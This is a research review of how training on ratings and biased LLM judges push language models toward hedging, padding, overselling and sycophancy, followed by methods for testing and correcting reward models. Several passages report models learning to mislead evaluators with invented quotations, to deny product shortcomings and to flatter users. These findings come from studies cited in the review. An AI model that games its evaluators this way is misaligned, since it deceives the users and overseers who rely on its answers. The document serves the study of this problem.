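People hardly agree on what counts as a weasel word. To check o3-mini's labels, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to judge answers to 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and category. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for both empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

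The automatic labels matched the majority on 25 of the 30 weasel-word cases. Because most of the answers had the same label, two judges labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 24. In a second study, people agreed with o3-mini's weasel-word verdicts 90% of the time, but they had seen its reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have persuaded them.

These problems make the 26.8 figure for weasel words very uncertain, but they don't explain the rise, because the same judge labelled the answers from before and after training, and random mistakes would affect both. A bigger concern is that the judge's instructions listed "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so it may have counted some honest doubt as evasion. The fall in admissions from 62.3% to 9.7% is more reliable because the researchers knew what the product list contained, and a language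 model only had to classify whether the assistant had claimed the feature, denied it or left it uncertain.

The use of simulated customers is a more serious limitation. In *RLHS*, 200 people shopped with one of two assistants. The first had learned from immediate ratings, and the second from ratings given after the simulated customer saw how the purchase had turned out. People initially rated the assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71.

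People therefore didn't notice the first assistant's misleading answers in time to mark them down, but they didn't clearly prefer those answers either. Training on real customers' ratings might have produced less overselling than training on Llama's. The study didn't include the untrained model, so we don't know whether people would have rated it lower.

The models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on a narrow sales task. Rewarding customer satisfaction encourages overselling more directly than rewarding good answers to all kinds of questions would. The smaller increases on BullshitEval and the political questions show that the habits can spread beyond shopping, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF would create them.

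### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

An earlier experiment on persuasion used real evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. A program earned the reward if it passed two simple tests.

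The researchers then asked people to decide whether answers from before and after training were correct. The 35 evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question, and the ten programming students had ten minutes. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions, so they had a reason to be careful.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
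|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, its accuracy rose and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

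The trained model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and with more convincing invented or selectively chosen evidence, and this mattered more here than hedging or padding. The evidence could be specific rather than vague. In one case the model supplied false quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the figures as a reason to agree. Training strengthens whatever earns approval on the task, and an evaluator with three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens can't check many details.

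People would probably catch more of the errors with more time, but the researchers didn't vary the time limit. Both of their models are also small by current standards.

### How wordy are current models?

Many newer models still write far more than a simple question requires. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some were unclear, such as "help", and needed a brief clarifying question. Others asked for a single fact or one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then counted how many extra characters each model used.

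The table shows the median excess for four models, all among the ten least wordy. The overall figure is the average of the three medians.

| Model | Overall | Unclear prompt | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models. When asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, it answered with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added details such as Jupiter's diameter. These details are true and some readers may enjoy them, but the answer is complete without them.

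The results don't establish a steady trend towards longer answers. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. GPT-5 was the most concise model on single facts, with a median excess of 8.5 characters.

Borisov and colleagues suggest that post-training causes much of the excess, which is plausible, but they tested only finished models. A model may have learned to write long answers by imitating long examples before any training on ratings began. Newer reward models that penalize length could also make answers shorter, though these penalties have side effects.

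There is less evidence on hedging in recent models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites 2025 research finding that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and so make limited use of hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues likewise found more confident phrasing in RLHF-trained models. This pattern is also consistent with the penalties that many automated evaluators give to stated uncertainty, but a model could have learned to sound decisive from other parts of its training.

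### Instructions, safety training and real uncertainty

A prompt can change how much a model hedges or pads without further training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to represent an institution's interests as well as the user's, weasel words rose by 13.9 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and empty rhetoric rose by 16.0 points in GPT-4o-mini's. Asking models to reason before answering also raised GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric, by 20.9 points, but reduced weasel words in most models.

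Companies often give their chatbots hidden instructions about tone and length, which could explain much of the hedging and padding users see in commercial products. Borisov and colleagues avoided this problem by sending their prompts without them. Instructions also can't explain the change in the shopping experiment, because the assistants had the same ones before and after RLHF.

Safety training, in which developers teach models to avoid harmful or partisan answers, may make models hedge on political questions. Liang and colleagues found weasel words in 83% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions about political opinions and in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o-mini's figure was 91% for questions that raised conspiracy theories in bad faith. The developers may have wanted their models to stay neutral, and "many people believe" can be an accurate way to report a dispute. The researchers didn't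 compare versions of the models with and without safety training, so the link to safety training is a guess.

Real uncertainty may lead to padding as well as hedging. In a 2025 study described by Borisov and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. The wordier answers were often less accurate, and they were more common when the model's probabilities showed greater uncertainty. A model might therefore pad mainly when it doesn't know the answer, even if no evaluator rewarded it for length.

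Researchers could separate these causes by giving one model the same questions before and after training on ratings, with no instructions about style. They would also need to record how often the starting model answers each question correctly. If the ratings reward padding itself, training should increase padding even on questions the model nearly always gets right. If uncertainty is the cause, padding should be concentrated on the questions it often gets wrong, both before and after training. Outsiders can run this test only when a developer releases both versions of the model.

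## How are hedging and padding connected to sycophancy?

A model can hedge or pad an answer to please a user rather than be candid, but neither is a reliable sign of sycophancy. Models give advice far more indirectly than people do, and LLM judges strongly prefer answers that flatter the user. But some models take the user's side without hedging, and in one large set of answers about personal conflicts, those that endorsed the user were shorter than the others.

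### Three ways to please a user

Suppose a user with two months' savings asks whether to quit a job and sell candles. A candid model would say that the savings are too small. A sycophantic model could hedge instead: "There may be a few things to think about around timing." It could hide the warning in padding, such as "What a brave and thoughtful plan! You clearly have a gift for this." Or it could give the warning, then switch to "Both views have merit" when the user replies "I don't agree" without offering a new argument.

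Hedging, kind words and giving way to an objection can all be innocent. The model may have real doubts about how fast candles sell, a kind word can make a warning easier to accept, and a user who objects may be right. The wording is sycophantic when it depends on what the user wants to hear instead of on the evidence. One way to test for this is to change who asks. If the model is blunt with a worried sister but vague with the would-be candle seller, its hedge depends on who is asking, not on doubts about candle sales.

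*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists "implicit agreement through hedging" as a form of sycophancy, along with changing position under pressure and false balance towards people who aren't present. There is less evidence on models moving to a middle position than on models fully reversing their answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models replaced their first answer with the user's 58.2% of the time. That figure alone doesn't measure sycophancy, since a model should change its answer when the user is right.

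### How much more indirect are models than people?

The main evidence on hedging comes from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which treats sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face". This is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can protect face by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge, and *ELEPHANT* counts indirectness as avoidance.

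The researchers asked 11 models 3,027 open-ended questions about relationships, identity and other personal matters. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer showed a given behaviour, and judged answers from people in the same way. The table shows the average rates.

| Measure | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassuring users about their feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
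| Indirectness | Hedging or giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting a questionable assumption in the question | 88% | 60% |

Indirectness had the largest gap, at 63 percentage points, though models varied widely. GPT-5 was indirect in about 53% of answers and GPT-4o in nearly all of them.

The gap doesn't show that all the extra hedging is sycophantic. *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, defined indirect language as hedging, expressing uncertainty, and offering suggestions instead of commands, so the measure combines stated uncertainty with noncommittal hedges and vagueness. In that version, the phrase "might help" appeared in 18% of the models' answers and 37% of GPT-4o's. "These strategies might help" is often accurate, because nobody knows which strategy will work for a stranger. The researchers also cite research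 in which people were more likely to take polite advice than harsh advice, and warn that confident advice can backfire if it is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues tested cases where an indirect answer is harder to justify. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and where the consensus on these posts was that the poster was at fault. The models were still indirect more often than the top-voted human comments. The gap averaged 57 points, and was 25 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence of sycophancy, although Reddit voters may like bluntness more than most people do.

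### Taking the user's side without hedging

The researchers' fourth measure, moral sycophancy, tests models by changing who asks. They took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. The models could answer only with a verdict for or against the person asking. On average, they cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. Those two verdicts contradict each other, so a model that gives both can't be following one set of moral views.

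If hedging were mainly a way of avoiding disagreement, the models that cleared both parties most often should also have been the most indirect when they answered freely. Some were, but others weren't:

| Model | Cleared both parties | Indirect with both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65% | 16% |

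Llama and DeepSeek told both parties they had done nothing wrong in about two thirds of the conflicts, but they seldom hedged with both. Claude hedged with both parties more than twice as often as it told both they had done nothing wrong. Counting hedges to measure sycophancy would therefore rank these three models in the wrong order.

A training experiment in the same paper also suggests that hedging and siding with the user are separate behaviors. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer direct answers wherever people had answered directly. On the advice questions, its rate of indirectness fell from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below it, and its excess validation fell from 59 points to 6. But its verdicts did not become more consistent, as it cleared both parties in 75% of conflicts, compared with 68% before. This was one small model, so larger ones might behave differently.

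### Current models and consumer apps

Klem and Peters repeated part of the *ELEPHANT* test with newer models in April and May 2026. They sent the same posts through each company's developer interface (API) and its consumer app. The indirectness figures come from 1,000 posts whose writers were judged at fault, and the moral sycophancy figures come from 1,000 two-sided conflicts.

| Model | Indirect, API | Indirect, app | Cleared both parties, API | Cleared both parties, app |
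|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 74.8% | 92.3% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.1% | 64.3% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 60.6% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.3% | 45.9% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

All four models were more indirect in the app. Companies often add instructions about tone to their apps, which could explain the difference, but Klem and Peters couldn't see those instructions and don't claim to know the cause. The two behaviours again didn't go together in DeepSeek, which was slightly more indirect in the app but cleared both parties about half as often there.

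The indirectness figures in the table are probably too high. GPT-4o was again the judge for these, though not for the verdicts on the two-sided conflicts, and two people checked 100 of its decisions. On the 74 answers where the two people agreed, they found indirectness in 20.3% and GPT-4o found it in 39.2%. The two people often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.36. Cheng and colleagues had found much better agreement, both among their three annotators and between the annotators and GPT-4o, but their annotators had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. Without that practice, people may not agree on how to tell tact from evasion. The comparison between app and API is more reliable than the individual figures, since the same judge scored both.

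### Do evaluators reward sycophancy?

Researchers have suspected for years that training on preferences makes models sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) compared correct answers with well-written ones that agreed with a user's mistaken belief. Both people and reward models preferred the sycophantic answer a "non-negligible fraction of the time".

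The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored highest. The more strongly they selected for high scores, the more the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and adjusted feedback to suit users' stated preferences. Selecting with a reward model designed to be less sycophantic consistently gave less sycophantic answers, so the Claude 2 reward model was at least partly responsible for the sycophancy.

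More recent work finds a weaker preference for agreement among people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far answers leaned towards the user's position in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and tied in 51.8%. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, close to the 57% for longer answers in the same collection. The more agreeable answer also won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and about 52% in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

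Much of this preference was reasonable, because it appeared when users were right. But in Chatbot Arena, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the chosen answer also leaned towards them more often, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the equivalent gap was −2.3 points. The three collections differ in their annotators, questions and instructions, so it isn't clear from this contrast which of these matters most.

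Preference data on hedging seems contradictory. In Cheng and colleagues' sample of 1,445 advice questions, 58% of preferred answers were indirect, compared with 54% of rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 47% and 41%. Both differences are statistically significant. But Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure" were slightly more common in rejected texts.

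The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found the phrases they studied in only about 5% of texts, so most of what *ELEPHANT* counts as indirect must be something milder, such as offering options. People may like an adviser who makes suggestions instead of giving commands, but still dislike one who admits to not knowing. Neither group matched the answers for content, so the differences could also reflect the quality of the answers.

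LLM judges favor flattery much more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite pairs of answers to be more or less sycophantic. The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people preferred it about 50% of the time. In one example, the sycophantic answer is padded with praise for the user's "insightful question" and expresses amazement at how well exercise suits human health, while the plain answer just states that research supports the benefits.

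The 50% figure doesn't necessarily mean that people are indifferent to flattery. Some may enjoy it while others find it irritating, and their preferences would cancel out. A judge that chooses the flattering answer four times in five would still be a poor fit for people who dislike flattery. The four reward models in the study were close to people on flattery, so the problem may lie more with prompted judges than with reward models.

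A judge's grading criteria could be one cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, that can lead a judge to reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose criteria either emphasised or suppressed such a value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected the values most likely to produce it.

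### Agreement can be short

Lamparth and colleagues found that sycophantic answers tended to be shorter, which suggests that padding with praise isn't the usual form of sycophancy. They studied 14,375 answers from eight models to r/AmITheAsshole posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge labelled each answer by whether it endorsed the poster. Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average, or roughly 20 words (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters). The comparison controlled for the model and the post, so the difference doesn't just reflect terse models that agree a lot or simple posts that need little discussion.

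A plausible reason is that disagreement takes more words. "You did nothing wrong" needs little support when the user already believes it, whereas an answer that faults the user has to give reasons and will often add sympathy to soften the criticism. The study didn't test this explanation, but a follow-up could, by counting how many of the extra words give reasons and how many give comfort.

The researchers also asked the models for separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts. Answers were only 15.0 characters shorter when the verdict favoured the post's author, and the confidence interval (−30.3 to 0.3) just includes zero. So length was related to whether an answer openly endorsed the author, but not reliably to the model's yes-or-no verdict.

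Neither result rules out padding with praise. A model could briefly endorse people in conflicts and still compliment people's poems at length. But an evaluator that penalises length to reduce flattery might penalise careful disagreement instead, at least on questions like these.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI gave its account of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

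The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update did well in offline evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update.

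This is OpenAI's own explanation, and the company didn't publish an experiment that removed the new reward and kept everything else the same. The explanation does fit the research on preferences. If the answers a bias favors win 59% of comparisons, the bias looks minor in a set of votes, but training can amplify it, as in the earlier padding example.

Users' immediate approval is also a poor guide to whether an answer was good for them. *ELEPHANT* cites *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), which reports experiments with 2,405 participants. People became less willing to take responsibility and apologise when a model validated their actions, but users often preferred the sycophantic models.

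OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found such an effect in a controlled test, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

The episode is better evidence about praise and agreement than about hedging. Cheng and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came months before the update, and it was already one of the most indirect models in their study. The update therefore cannot have caused that indirectness.

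### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they discourage evasive hedging while asking for honest uncertainty. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest. Claude may decline to give an opinion, but it should be open about how confident it is and generally avoid being deliberately vague. Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the typical faults of an overcautious model. It wants Claude to present the main views on contested political questions fairly, but says this doesn't excuse false balance. Claude would break that rule if it fell back, unprompted, on "both views have merit" when the evidence clearly favours one view.

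OpenAI covers similar ground in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. It tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, and not to change the facts in an answer to suit the way a user phrases the question. It also discourages excessive hedging, disclaimers and redundant text. For uncertainty, OpenAI gives a rough order of preference:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

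Anthropic and OpenAI would probably agree about most of the examples in this section, although Anthropic relies more on general principles and OpenAI more on specific rules. Both would object to "There may be a few things to think about around timing" if the model had concluded that the plan was reckless, but would accept "I'm not sure how fast candles sell, but two months' savings is probably too little."

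OpenAI's order is almost the same as the one Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models, but it has "no answer" in the middle. The five reward models they tested usually broke the proposed order by scoring a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. None of the five was OpenAI's, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI trains against its own rules. But a developer that adopted OpenAI's order and then trained a model with one of those five would be rewarding confident wrong answers, which the order ranks last.

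## How can evaluators be tested and corrected?

Testing an evaluator takes only a few hundred matched pairs and some human votes, but correcting it is harder. Statistical controls can reduce the effect of length on a leaderboard, and retraining or editing a reward model can weaken its preference for vague answers or its penalty for hedges. But a correction that works on a fixed set of test answers can still make a model worse when a developer trains with it. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers but also made more of them wrong.

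### Building the pairs

The test questions should resemble those the evaluator will score in practice, because the same reward model can score longer answers higher in general advice and lower in maths. Each question needs two answers that differ in one feature. To test a hedge, the tester can add "I'm not sure, but" to one copy of an answer, and should also include an equally long version that expresses no doubt. Testing padding or vagueness requires rewriting the answer, and the double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues used leaves traces of the rewriting model in both versions.

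The tester then has to check that rewriting didn't change the content. One way is to list the claims in both answers and discard any pair in which a claim was added, dropped or made false. Telling the rewriting model to preserve the content isn't enough, as shown by the new details in the lengthened example from Bharadwaj and colleagues.

The prompts and templates need checking too. In the same paper's appendix, the prompt for removing headings and lists is identical to the sycophancy prompt, which is for removing language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers did use that prompt, the supposedly unstructured answers could have kept their lists. Bad templates can also make a bias appear where there is none, which may have happened in Datta and Baitalik's pilot.

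### Collecting the verdicts

When a judge compares two answers, testers should present each pair in both orders. A judge that always chooses the first answer would have a skew rate for padding of 100% if the padded answer always came first and 0% if it always came second. With both orders, the rate is 50%, and testers can see that the judge reversed its verdict on every pair. They can simply count a pair as a tie when the verdict changes with the order. Reward models score each answer separately, so they don't need this step.

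People should vote on the same pairs, ideally people who resemble the intended readers and didn't write the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid online raters $1 per vote, for three to four minutes' work. At that rate, collecting three votes on each of 100 pairs would cost about $300 per feature, plus any fees.

The votes also show how much agreement a tester can expect. On pairs that had a majority, about 28% of individual votes differed from it in the length test and about 14% in the vagueness test. A judge that disagrees with the majority on 28% of the length pairs is therefore doing about as well as a single human rater, and perhaps slightly better, since each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

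### Reading the results

Suppose a judge prefers the padded version in 60 of 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 0.049. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The judge might strongly favour padding or hardly favour it at all. With 400 pairs and the same 60% rate, the interval would be about 55% to 65%.

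Now suppose people prefer the padded version in only 40 of the 100 pairs. The skew rates differ by 20 points, but the judge and the people could disagree on anywhere from 20% to 100% of the pairs:

| How the choices overlap | Pairs on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| The judge chooses the padded version in all 40 of the people's pairs, and in 20 others | 20 |
| The judge's choices are unrelated to the people's | about 52 |
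| The judge chooses the padded version in exactly the 60 pairs where people reject it | 100 |

Skew rates alone don't distinguish these cases. The miscalibration rate does, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors. A rate of 30% could mean that the judge wrongly favoured padding in 30% of pairs, wrongly rejected it in 30%, or made a mixture of both errors. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in training, while errors in one direction push the model towards using more padding or less. A test should therefore report both measures.

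For a reward model, the tester should also report the average score gap between the two versions, because the size of the gap affects training and neither measure captures it.

### Taking length out of a leaderboard

Some corrections leave the evaluator alone and adjust the rankings calculated from its verdicts. The best known is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled version fits a regression to the verdicts:

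P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(a + b × tanh(d / s) + c × g)

Here a is the difference in quality between the two models, and d is the difference in length between their two answers. Dividing d by s, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts it on a common scale. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so once the length difference is large, increasing it further has little effect. The weight b measures how much length affects the verdicts. In the last term, g is the difficulty of the instruction, and c allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

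After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

For example, let a be −0.2 and b be 0.8, ignore difficulty, and suppose every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term adds 0.61. The model's ordinary win rate is sigmoid(0.41), or about 60%, but its length-controlled win rate is sigmoid(−0.2), or about 45%. (Real answers have to vary in length, or the regression couldn't separate a from b.)

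Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes. It adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry formula, then ranks models by their estimated strength after adjusting for those differences. It fits one set of style weights for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model.

Neither regression distinguishes padding from useful detail. If a model wins because its longer answers include a step that others leave out, the regression may attribute part of that success to length and remove that part from the score. The control for length is also incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Yuan and colleagues in which one model followed instructions to write answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%.

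Hedging and vagueness aren't among the controlled features. A leaderboard could add a count of phrases such as "I'm not sure", but models tend to hedge more when they are wrong. The regression could then attribute losses caused by errors to hedging, and a less accurate model would rise in the ranking.

These methods also correct only the ranking. A developer who trains a model on the judge's original verdicts still trains it on the bias.

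### Telling the judge to ignore filler

The easiest way to change a judge's verdicts is to change its instructions. But the standard prompt that Zheng and colleagues published for comparing answers already includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 still failed the paper's repeated-list test. If that test used the standard prompt, the instruction did little to help those two judges avoid the error.

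Specific instructions may work better than a general warning. The graders for SimpleQA get sample answers that show how to treat a hedge, which leaves less to interpretation. A developer could similarly show a judge a padded answer beside a plain one and explain that the two deserve the same mark. The effect probably depends on the judge, and extra instructions can backfire. When Soumik asked judges to analyse the answers step by step, GPT-4o and Claude shifted their preference towards the longer answer.

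The developer should therefore run the same matched pairs with the old prompt and the new one. The test also needs pairs in which the longer answer is more complete, because otherwise a prompt that makes the judge penalise all long answers would look like a success.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples designed to reduce the reward for biases such as vagueness. They took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to be vague, and trained the reward model to score the original chosen answer above it. They did the same for the other biases, using 500 to 1,000 new examples for each, and added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

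On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results varied widely by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew rate (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
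| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Miscalibration for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though this could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did.

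The result for length shows why a test needs both measures. After retraining, the reward models chose the longer version much less often, which brought their overall rate closer to people's. But their agreement with people on individual pairs rose only slightly. They may have learned to reject some of the longer answers that people liked.

When the researchers retrained the model on the combined examples for length, jargon and vagueness, the preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%. This suggests that one round of retraining can reduce several biases with little loss of general accuracy.

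It is less clear how well the training generalises. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, apparently with the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. A stricter test would use vague answers written by people or by another model. The vague training answers were also rewrites of answers that had already lost a comparison, so many were probably worse in other ways.

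The researchers didn't try the method on hedges, which would need two kinds of examples. To follow the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed, the training data would have to prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when the answer is wrong. If the hedged version lost every comparison, the reward model would learn to penalise doubt whether or not the answer was right.

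### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. The model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from them. Each list can be treated as a point in space. If hedged answers tend to lie to one side of unhedged ones, the direction from the unhedged group to the hedged group represents hedging.

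To find that direction, the researchers ran the model on direct and hedged versions of many answers. They averaged the activations for each version, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. They could then remove the direction from the activations of any new answer:

new activations = old activations − (old activations · direction) × direction

The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how far the activations extend along the direction. For example, if the activations are (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction gives new activations of (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product with the direction is zero, so the score can no longer depend on that direction.

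The method reduced the penalty for hedges. It also led each of the five reward models to prefer the direct version when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and the hedged version when it had not, which is close to what a fair evaluator would do.

The researchers found the length direction from ordinary and lengthened correct solutions to maths problems. Removing it narrowed the gap between how the models treated short and long solutions, without reducing accuracy on the short ones. It reduced both the older model's preference for length and the newer models' excessive penalty for it. Accuracy on RewardBench2 did not fall significantly.

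Fein and colleagues report that the method did not work on sycophancy. They attribute such failures to biases that depend on context and are entangled with other features. This is plausible because a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" looks much the same in every answer, while "You're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong.

The method needs few labelled examples and works on a finished reward model. But it requires access to the model's activations, so developers can't use it on a judge available only through an API, such as GPT-4o.

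### Two length corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether removing a length direction still helps when a reward model chooses among many answers. They compared this removal with a 2025 method from Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to scores and lengths across many answers and subtracts the curve from each score.

A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. Each reward model scored them before and after correction, and an LLM judge compared the two top-scoring answers. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that the judge preferred the corrected reward model's top answers more often, after controlling for length. The correlations are between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

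| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting curve | After removing direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
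| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When the researchers pooled answers to all the prompts, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger relationship between length and score than before, now in favour of short answers.

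A likely reason is that much of the pooled correlation comes from differences between prompts. The curve attributes those differences to length, so it subtracts too much from the longer of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model that chooses among answers compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within prompts rather than the pooled one.

Removing the direction did better overall, although it made AllenAI's choices worse. Most of the changes are small, and the comparison may favour removing the direction for two reasons. Three of the method's developers, Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer, also worked on the comparison, and the curve was tested with a default setting although Huang and colleagues had reported better results with another. In Huang and colleagues' tests, training models with the corrected rewards raised their length-controlled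 win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

### A length penalty with a side effect

A correction can also reduce the bias it targets but make something else worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this **reward bias substitution**. When a developer stops rewarding one feature, training still favors answers with higher scores, so it may reinforce another feature that the reward model scores highly.

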